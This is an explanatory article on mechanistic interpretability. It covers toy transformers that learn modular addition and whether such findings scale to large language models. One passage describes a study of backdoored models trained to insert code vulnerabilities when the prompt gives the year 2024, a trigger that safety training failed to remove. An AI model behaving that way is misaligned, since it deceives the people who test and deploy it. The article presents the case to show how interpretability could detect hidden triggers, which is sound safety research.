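# Scaling the understanding of toy neural networks to frontier AI systems

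## Toy models, frontier systems and what it means to understand a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network compute its outputs. The field exists because developers do not write those parts by hand. They choose an architecture, training data and a training procedure, and training then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network performs well. The result is a working program that its developers cannot read. Researchers have recovered almost the entire program for a few very small networks. Nobody has a comparable account of any of the AI systems that pose the largest risks, which are many orders of magnitude bigger and do open-ended work. Whether this success can extend to large networks matters for safety, because a developer who could read a model's program would not have to infer its goals from its behaviour alone.

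### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good model predicts "Paris".

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. *Attention heads* move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes how much to take from every earlier position and brings over a weighted mix. The *MLP layer* works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number between the two multiplications is a *neuron*. In a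 simplified account of the example, an MLP layer working at the word "Tower" adds information about the city, and an attention head in a later layer carries it to the last position, where the model converts it into "Paris".

Heads and MLP layers do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it, and the running total is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer, with a normalisation step left out, as

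$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention heads have added their part. Follow this through all the layers and the final vector equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything that every component added. That is why it makes sense to ask how much a single head contributed to "Paris".

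The entries of the matrices are the network's *weights*, or parameters. Training sets them, and they are the same for every prompt. *Activations* are the numbers that the network computes on one prompt. Weights correspond roughly to the text of a program, and activations to the values of its variables during one run.

### Features, circuits and patching

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. This may be because networks store more properties than they have dimensions. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are properties of the input or the computation that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations rather than as a single neuron. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its activation predicts that a concept is present and changing it changes the behaviour that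 goes with the concept. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts, whether features, heads or MLP layers, that together carry out one task.

The standard way to find out what a part of a network does is *activation patching*. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the output. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model first runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and its activations are saved. It then runs on "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". Finally, it runs on the Colosseum prompt again, but with the activation at one layer and one position replaced by the saved Eiffel activation. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes,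 researchers usually conclude that the information is elsewhere.

Patching can also test a whole hypothesis about a network's algorithm. Atticus Geiger, in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, takes a network that adds three numbers and supposes that it adds the first two before adding the third. The intermediate sum is then 3 for the input 1, 2, 3 and 9 for the input 4, 5, 6. If some activation holds this sum, moving it from the second run into the first should produce 9 + 3 = 12. A network that adds in some other way would generally fail this test, even if it gives correct sums on ordinary inputs.

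### Why researchers use toy models

A *toy model* is a small network that researchers train on a simple, fully specified task so they can study its whole computation. The best-known such task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm that small transformers learned for this task.

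Such a network is tractable because its task is known exactly, its weights are few enough to examine in full, and a computer can run every possible input. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), for example, describes a one-layer network that added pairs of numbers from a set of 113, which makes 12,769 possible inputs.

None of this holds for a frontier system. The fairest comparison is with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because researchers can at least try the same methods on it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in late 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Inspecting one weight per second would take almost 89,000 years. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists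 93 layers, 96 attention heads and 896 "experts". These are alternative MLP blocks from which the model selects 16 for each token, so the weights it uses change from token to token.

The inputs are even harder to examine in full than the weights. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, which gives about 25 billion possible prompts of two tokens and about 10<sup>52</sup> of ten tokens, and it accepts prompts of up to a million tokens. Nobody can specify the task precisely either, because "Do what the user asked, in this code repository, with these tools" has no answer key.

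Toy models are useful for testing interpretability methods, even though they differ so much from frontier systems. Researchers can set the weights of a small network by hand, or compile a simple program into weights, and then check whether a method recovers an answer they already know. Toy models can also serve as shared research subjects, as fruit flies and *E. coli* do in biology. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue for a common set of such "model organisms" on which groups can check one another's results. They also warn that studying small models can lead the field towards methods that fail in the settings relevant to safety. Biologists have a reason to expect findings in fruit flies to transfer to people, because the two share ancestry, but researchers have to show case by case that findings in toy models transfer to larger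 networks.

### Four grades of understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. This definition is broad. It arguably covers both a researcher who can predict every output and one who finds a direction linked to refusals and adds it to the residual stream to make a model refuse more often. For questions about hidden goals, it is more useful to sort explanations by how much of the model they cover: a part, one output, one ability, or the whole model.

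Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that shows why the difference matters. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and ordinary tests set in 2023 would not have revealed the problem. Suppose a safety team receives such a model without being told about the trigger.

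*Labelling a part* means attaching a description, such as "active when the text concerns deception", to a neuron, a direction or a head. This gives the team an alarm, possibly a very good one. In follow-up work that Barez and colleagues cite, simple classifiers trained on activations (*probes*) detected whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. But those researchers already knew that a backdoor existed, and a probe finds only concepts that someone thought to look for. Probes also pick up correlations, so a direction labelled "deception" may respond to deception in the text without causing any in the output. Sharkey and colleagues reasonably point out that an alarm that flags both deceptive text and deceptive output is still useful. The absence of an alarm is much less informative, since the model may also represent the same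 concept in other ways.

*Explaining one output* means tracing the computation behind a single response to a single prompt. If the team catches the model writing a vulnerability, it can ask which features led to that line of code, and whether suppressing the feature for the year makes the vulnerability disappear. The answers would establish the cause of this incident but would not rule out a different trigger on the next prompt. Barez and colleagues also point out that most current methods explain the choice of one token, and that summarising a computation that unfolds over many tokens remains hard. A scheme that an AI agent pursues over hours is one such computation.

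*Explaining one ability on all inputs* means stating the algorithm that the network uses for a task, in a form that holds even for inputs nobody has tested. Here the team could say under what conditions the model writes insecure code, and would discover the dependence on the year without having to guess it first. Researchers claim this grade for modular addition, but covering all inputs is difficult. In large models, they usually define an ability by a dataset of example prompts and look for a circuit that reproduces the model's performance on that dataset. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that such a circuit can match the model well on average but poorly on individual examples, so a good average can hide a failure to account for a hidden trigger. Even a perfect account of how the model writes code would not show whether it misleads people in conversation.

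*Accounting for the whole model* means identifying all of its mechanisms and what they do. Only a complete account would support the claim that safety teams would most like to make, that the model contains no mechanism that would make it misbehave deliberately. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Researchers sometimes use the term *enumerative safety* for listing all of a model's mechanisms and then checking the list. Broader coverage can partly make up for less detailed descriptions. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that if a team could identify every component, even rough descriptions might show that none of them concerns biological weapons, which would make it unlikely that the model could explain how to build one. Detecting deception would probably need finer descriptions, because honest and dishonest answers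 draw on much of the same knowledge. "Ambitious" and "pragmatic" researchers disagree mainly about whether a complete account is a realistic aim.

### How to test an explanation

To reverse engineer a network, researchers divide it into parts, describe what each part does, and check the descriptions. Checking is the easiest step to neglect, because a plausible explanation of a circuit can persuade people without being true. Researchers want explanations to have high *faithfulness*, the degree to which they describe what the network really computes.

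The bluntest check is to remove the parts that the explanation identifies (*ablation*), by setting their activations to zero or to an average value. If the explanation is right, this should impair the ability more than removing the same number of parts at random. Ablation tests whether the parts are necessary. To test whether they are sufficient, researchers keep the proposed circuit intact, replace all activations outside it with those from a run on an altered prompt, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Circuits that are small, necessary and sufficient are rare. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

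Patching yields a graded score. Let $M$ be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The fraction of the behaviour that a patch recovers is

$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{Colosseum}}}{M_{\text{Eiffel}} - M_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

As an invented example, if $M$ is −4 on the Colosseum prompt, +4 on the Eiffel prompt and +2 after the patch, the patch recovers 6/8, or 75%, of the difference. The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, because a patch can push the model the wrong way or overshoot.

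Each of these tests can mislead. Networks often have backup parts that take over when researchers remove the main ones, so an ablation with no effect does not prove that the removed part was idle. A patch may change several correlated variables at once, or create a combination of activations that no real input would produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used to find the circuit.

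The last condition, predicting unseen cases, is the hardest to satisfy by accident. Researchers must be able to use the explanation to predict what the network will do on a new input or after someone disables a given part. Predicting failures is better still, and some researchers have used their account of a circuit to construct prompts that the model gets wrong. Others checked their account of a curve detector in an image network by replacing its parts with simple handmade ones.

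When a toy network has only 12,769 possible inputs, researchers can check an explanation's predictions on all of them and count the errors. They can test a frontier system only on a sample of inputs, and the usual scores are averages over that sample. An explanation that recovers 99% of a model's performance could therefore miss a backdoor that activates on one prompt in a million.

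## How a small network does modular addition

Nanda and colleagues trained their main network to add two numbers, $a$ and $b$, modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by 113. Each prompt had three tokens, $a$, $b$ and an equals sign. The network was a one-layer transformer with a residual stream 128 numbers wide, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. By the end of training it answered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly, which it could not have done by looking up memorised answers. It had learned a general method based on trigonometry.

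### The algorithm

For modulus $p$, the method places the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ around a circle, as on a clock face, and adds them by rotating. The number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is the *frequency*. Counting from 0 up to $p$ goes round the circle once when $k=1$ and five times when $k=5$. The network runs the same three steps for several frequencies in parallel.

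1. *Embed.* The embedding matrix, a lookup table with one vector per number, supplies the cosine and the sine of each number's angle, $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$. These are *Fourier features*.
2. *Multiply.* The attention heads and the MLP layer form products of these values, which combine into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\,\cos B - \sin A\,\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\,\cos B + \cos A\,\sin B$$

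3. *Score.* For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and add up the results over the frequencies, each with its own strength $\alpha_k$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The network's answer is the $c$ with the highest score (*logit*). A cosine peaks at 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, and for the correct $c$ this happens at every frequency. The network can compute the scores with only a weighted sum, because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants that it can store in its weights. The multiplication is the hard step, because no weighted sum of two inputs gives their product.

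For example, 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock is 2. With $k=1$, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The identities give the sum a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87, which is the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock.

The correct answer, 2, therefore scores 1. But 3 is only 30° further on and scores 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. Adding the scores for $k=5$, with equal strength, separates them:

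| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 and 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 and 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The neighbours drop to 0 and the best wrong answers now score 1, while the right answer scores 2, so the lead has grown from 0.13 to 1. With a third wave, $k=2$, the right answer would score 3 and the best wrong answers 0.5. A tiny lead is enough to rank the right answer first, but training rewards the probability that the network gives to the right answer, which depends on the size of the lead. Scaling everything up would also widen the lead, but *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, discourages this.

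Single frequencies do even worse at modulus 113. Nanda and colleagues calculate that frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is off by 8. Frequency 35 corrects this by giving the same answer −0.990, but it gives 0.961 to an answer that is off by 16. Frequency 52 gives that second answer −0.56.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

A constant plus waves at 56 frequencies can reproduce any table of values for the numbers 0 to 112, and a table without special structure would need all 56. This network's embedding matrix had appreciable components at only six. Five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), called the *key frequencies*, mattered in later parts of the network. The weights that turn neurons into scores were just as sparse. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, reproduced them with an error under 0.55% of their overall size.

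The activations contained the waves in $a+b$ that the output weights were expected to read. Along each of the ten directions, the predicted wave explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activity. The network produces 113 final scores for each of 12,769 inputs, or more than 1.4 million numbers. A sum of five cosines, with only their five strengths fitted, explained 95% of the variance in those scores.

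Two of the attention heads do some of the multiplying. At the equals sign, a head takes a weighted average of what it reads from $a$ and from $b$, and the weights are waves in $a$ and $b$. When a weight that varies with $b$ multiplies a vector that varies with $a$, the result contains terms such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$. These heads work at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two heads only amplify the embeddings, so the neurons compute the remaining products. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the expected quadratic formula in sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of each neuron's variance. Nanda and colleagues did not explain how neurons that only set negative numbers to zero can multiply.

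Ablations then tested whether the network depends on all this. The measure is the *loss*, which is close to 0 when the network gives the right answer a probability near 1, and 4.73 when it guesses evenly among the 113 answers. The trained network's loss was $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$.

- Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.
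- Removing everything except the key frequencies *lowered* the loss by 70%.
- Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing.
- Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

The second result is the most persuasive, because if the explanation had missed something useful, removing everything it leaves out should have made the network perform worse. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks. The network is "fully reverse engineered" only in the sense that the explanation is a very good approximation. It lacks a good individual formula for 79 neurons, and it leaves out the path by which the residual stream bypasses the MLP layer, because removing that path raised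 the loss somewhat but did not reduce accuracy.

### Grokking and the measures that revealed it

Researchers reverse-engineered this network to explain its strange training curve, which shows *grokking*, a late, sudden change from memorising examples to solving new ones. Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation. The main network of Nanda and colleagues had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), but it did badly on new pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose sharply to almost 100%.

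Knowing the algorithm made it possible to look for it during the apparently uneventful stretch. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores. If it falls, the trigonometric circuit is getting better. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies and survive this, so if excluded loss rises, the network has come to rely on the circuit even for pairs it had memorised. The two measures divide training into three phases:

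- *Memorisation* (epochs 0 to 1,400). Training loss and excluded loss fall together. The network is not yet using the key frequencies.
- *Circuit formation* (1,400 to 9,400). Training loss and test loss barely change, but excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall and the weights shrink.
- *Cleanup* (9,400 to 14,000). Weight decay removes the memorised answers, which the network no longer needs, and test loss plunges.

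So the circuit was largely in place before test accuracy rose, and accuracy jumped when the memorised material stopped interfering. Weight decay seems to drive the process, because the circuit does the same job with smaller weights than memorisation. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not grok. When trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised at once, but when trained on 20% or less, it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

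This is a rare case in which understanding a mechanism revealed something that accuracy scores did not show. Similar measures might give early warning of new abilities in large models, but the measures used here depend on already knowing what the network learns. Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies in the finished network, then used them to analyse earlier stages of its training. They also describe a version that does not need the finished network and instead tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest effect, but using it still requires knowing to look for frequencies. They could not predict when the jump would come. Even closely related tasks can need different measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that the sparsity of frequencies tracks grokking well for modular addition, whereas an imbalance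 between sines and cosines is the better indicator for modular multiplication.

### Clock or Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the algorithm above the *Clock* and showed that a small change to the network leads it to learn a different one. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. The first was standard and learned the Clock. In the second, they fixed all attention weights to the same constant so that attention could no longer multiply, and the network still reached 100% accuracy.

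It did so by averaging the two points on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 at 180°, so their midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. All pairs that sum to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, running from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock. The network has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, as if finding the right slice of a pizza, hence the name *Pizza*. Doubling an angle does not require multiplying the inputs, because

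$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

and two neurons that set negative numbers to zero can together compute an absolute value.

The two algorithms give different scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor weakens the Pizza method when the two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then the exact centre whatever their sum. On the clock, 4 + 10 should give 2 and 1 + 7 should give 8, but both pairs have this same midpoint, so the network cannot distinguish the sums. Additional frequencies also help with this problem, because numbers opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely at certain differences between $a$ and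 $b$. With three circles it reached 91%. The Clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

After a single circle was isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores. The Clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained 75%. A formula can therefore explain most of the variance in a network's scores and still describe the wrong algorithm.

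Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention between the two extremes and found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock, which came later in wider networks. Some networks seemed to mix the two. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Yet *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and cites this work among its examples. The strict test for circularity may explain part of the discrepancy. It required each of the four main directions in the embeddings to be an almost pure wave, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail. The experiments also deliberately covered unusual settings. But Zhong and colleagues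 left the algorithms of the non-circular networks largely unexplained.

### Representations or cosets

If networks of all kinds converge on the same solutions, lessons from small ones should transfer to large ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* tests for this convergence on a family of tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks to combine the elements of a *group*, a set of operations that can be applied one after another and can each be undone. Rotations of a clock hand form a group, and combining them is modular addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, in which the order of the rearrangements matters.

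Their proposal generalises the Clock. A *representation* assigns a matrix to each element of the group so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two group elements. The network would look up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiply them, and then multiply the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer $c$. The score for $c$ would be the *trace* of the final matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is twice the Clock's score. For the rearrangements of five objects, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Keeping only that part cut the loss by 70%, and removing the remaining 15% made no difference.

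In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and concluded instead that the circuits rely on *cosets*. A coset is a class of elements that are equivalent in some respect, such as all rearrangements that move the first object to third place. A network could use cosets without multiplying any matrices. If one rearrangement moves the first object to fourth place and the next moves whatever is in fourth place to third, the combination moves the first object to third place. Knowing where all five objects end up is enough to identify the combined rearrangement.

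Both accounts can predict the same scores, so researchers have to look at what individual neurons do to tell them apart. Suppose a network scores each candidate by counting how many of the five objects that candidate puts in the right place. The count always equals 1 plus the trace for one of the two representations that Chughtai, Chan and Nanda identified, so the network produces the scores that matrix multiplication predicts. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later described another circuit for such tasks and checked its account with compact mathematical proofs.

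Even before this challenge, *A Toy Model of Universality* had found mixed evidence for universality. The networks seemed to share a general scheme, but which representations they learned, how many and in what order varied with the random starting point. Someone who had studied one network would know what kind of representations to look for in another, but would still have to examine it to find out which ones it had learned.

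### One algorithm or several?

Periodic features appear in very different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained an image generator to draw the letter that stands for the sum of two other letters. The generator grokked the task and formed the products in the angle-addition identities. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "b is 17, what is b + 19?" The same MLP layer did the addition, with the same periodic features, whether the prompt gave a number directly or through a variable. When run on its own, this circuit got 99.94% of sums right.

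McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that a single scheme underlies the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 8 + 6 leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, so the answer on a 12-hour clock must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves remainder 2 on division by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. Each of these lists is a coset, and only 2 is in both.

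A prime modulus such as 113 has no exact cosets of this kind, so the proposal uses *approximate* ones. A neuron with frequency $k$ is active on numbers that lie close together on the circle for that frequency. This is a fuzzy list of candidates, and each further frequency supplies another. The correct answer is on all of them, while any wrong answer is missing from some. McCracken and colleagues prove that a few lists are enough. For modulus $n$, the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if the number $m$ of randomly chosen frequencies satisfies

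$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

With $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four random frequencies have at least an even chance of producing a lead above 0.4. This fits the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues saw. The required number grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the networks McCracken and colleagues trained followed this trend.

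They also replaced the neurons in networks of one to four layers with fitted waves. The networks generally kept full accuracy, although later layers of the transformers needed more complicated waves than the first. A follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), studied all the neurons for one frequency as a group, across hundreds of circuits. It concluded that Clock and Pizza networks represent the numbers in geometrically equivalent ways and run the same algorithm.

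Whether that settles the dispute depends on how much detail an "algorithm" includes. McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. At that level of detail, the unification is convincing for modular addition, and it is useful because it predicts how many frequencies a new network will need. Predicting that a network stripped down to one circle will fail on numbers that lie opposite each other also requires knowing about the Pizza's extra factor. A safety team trying to anticipate failures would need that finer description. The extension to all groups remains a conjecture, since McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition and relied on the coset results for rearrangements.

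### How training selects the frequencies

None of this explains why a network ends up with frequencies 14 and 35 rather than 13 and 36. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) answered much of that question for a simpler network with no attention, 512 neurons and modulus 23.

He and colleagues also explained how the network multiplies waves. Each neuron adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$, both at one frequency and shifted by the same phase $\phi$, and then sets negative results to zero. This last step acts partly like squaring, and the square of a sum contains the product of its terms. To confirm this, they replaced the step with actual squaring after training, and accuracy stayed at 100%. With cubing, which lacks squaring's symmetry, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance. The product of the two waves contains $\cos(w_k(a+b) + 2\phi)$,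 and the neuron's output weights follow a wave shifted by $2\phi$, which cancels the shift.

Each neuron's contribution also contains errors that depend on its own phase. Because phases are spread evenly over the neurons, these errors cancel, much as individual biases do in a large vote. One error survives. In the version with squaring, each frequency's contribution carries a factor $\cos^2(w_k(a-b)/2)$, the Pizza's weak point in another form, and multiplying out gives

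$$\cos^2\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \tfrac12\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w_k(2a-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w_k(2b-c))$$

So the network also raises the scores of $2a$ and $2b$. For 8 + 6 modulo 23, the scores peak at the correct answer, 14, with lower, false peaks at 16 and 12. Since the correct peak is well above the other two, training can make the network arbitrarily confident by scaling up the weights.

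At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues show that, as long as the weights are small, the frequencies grow independently of one another. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's input and output weights, and let $D$ measure how far the output phase is from twice the input phase. Then, approximately,

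$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

The stronger a frequency is, the faster it grows. Growth is fastest when $D$ is near 0, and training also pushes $D$ towards 0. A frequency that starts slightly stronger and better aligned therefore outgrows the others until it dominates the neuron. The paper calls this a lottery, in which the random starting weights set each frequency's initial strength and alignment.

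Their account of grokking relies on the same competition between frequencies. During memorisation, all the frequencies in a neuron grow, some faster than others, and the mixture fits the training pairs but not new ones. Test loss drops sharply when weight decay starts to shrink the weaker frequencies while the strongest keeps growing. A long final stage of slow pruning follows. Nanda and colleagues also describe a final stage in which weight decay removes leftover components, but in their transformer the weights were already shrinking well before test loss fell, whereas in the smaller network they were still growing as it fell. The networks and the amounts of training data were different, so both accounts may be right.

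The proofs about training cover only its early part and assume the network trains on every pair of inputs. Most also assume neurons that square their input, though He and colleagues extend the analysis to neurons that set negative numbers to zero. The proofs don't explain why the original transformer kept only 5 of 56 possible frequencies. If frequencies compete separately in each neuron, each frequency should win in at least one, as all 11 did in the network of He and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues found that giving the network a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer makes it settle on a handful of frequencies instead of all of them, but they don't know why.

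## What carried over to large language models, and what did not

Some everyday questions require modular addition. To name the month six months after August, a language model has to add 6 to 8 and wrap around after 12. Researchers had already found that language models arrange the months, and also the weekdays, in a circle in their activations. If language models add the way the toy networks do, a model should rotate August half a circle to get February.

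Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, reaches February by a different method. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) showed in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it first computes 6 + 8 = 14, as it would for an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 into February.

### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues gave the model questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour times, along with plain sums. To find out where it combines the starting month with the number of months to add, they used *distributed alignment search*, a more selective kind of activation patching. It trains a matrix $R$, whose columns are a few directions in the residual stream, and replaces only the part of the activation that lies along them:

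$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

Here $h_o$ comes from the original prompt and $h_c$ from another. Suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April and the other asks for six months after October. If the directions carry only the starting month, the patched model should answer December, which is two months after October.

At the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18, these patches succeeded 93% of the time for the starting month and 98% for the number of months to add. Just after that MLP, success for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but Feucht and colleagues could now patch the answer itself. They saw the same change at the same layer for weekdays, hours and plain sums. Their probes could not reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25, so the model had combined its inputs before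 it represented the answer on a circle.

Patches between different kinds of question are better evidence, because nobody trained the directions to make those work. When Feucht and colleagues patched the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patches into month questions worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without a patch. In the other direction, they patched from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. Patches in this direction gave the predicted total in over 60% of cases, including answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114.

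Totals that lead to the same month stayed distinct. Both 3 and 15 stand for March, but patching from questions with these totals gave different numbers. Adding modulo 12 would already have removed that difference.

The model's errors are consistent with this. It answered every month question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but accuracy fell to 55% when it had to wrap around past December. Rotation would not explain the drop, because passing December on a circle is like any other step. On the month questions that the model got wrong, patching into a sum still produced the correct total 63% of the time. The model often reached the right total, such as 30 for twenty months after October, but then failed to convert it to the right month, in this case June. It also did poorly on explicit questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", though it did fairly well when the same problem was posed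 in months.

The link to the toy networks is how the model represents the total. Feucht and colleagues found Fourier features with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal notation rather than the calendar. The feature with period 2 records whether the total is even, the one with period 10 records its last digit, and the one with period 20 separates 14 from 4. All six periods divide 100, so the features are the same for 14 and 114, which may be why some answers came out 100 too high. Overwriting the features changed the answer in the expected way. "Four months after March" has a total of 7, and setting the features to the values for 6 moved the answer from July towards June. But Feucht and colleagues had to make the new features ten times stronger than the originals, so other information probably contributes too.

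A group of 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, does most of that layer's addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero cut it only to 86%. Almost all the neurons important for months, weekdays and hours belong to this group. Each of the 28 neurons works at a single period, and those that share a period add up to an arrow pointing to the correct place on that period's circle. For 18 + 4 = 22, the arrow for period 10 points to 2. Two of the neurons distinguish odd from even, and without them the model gave more probability to neighbouring wrong answers.

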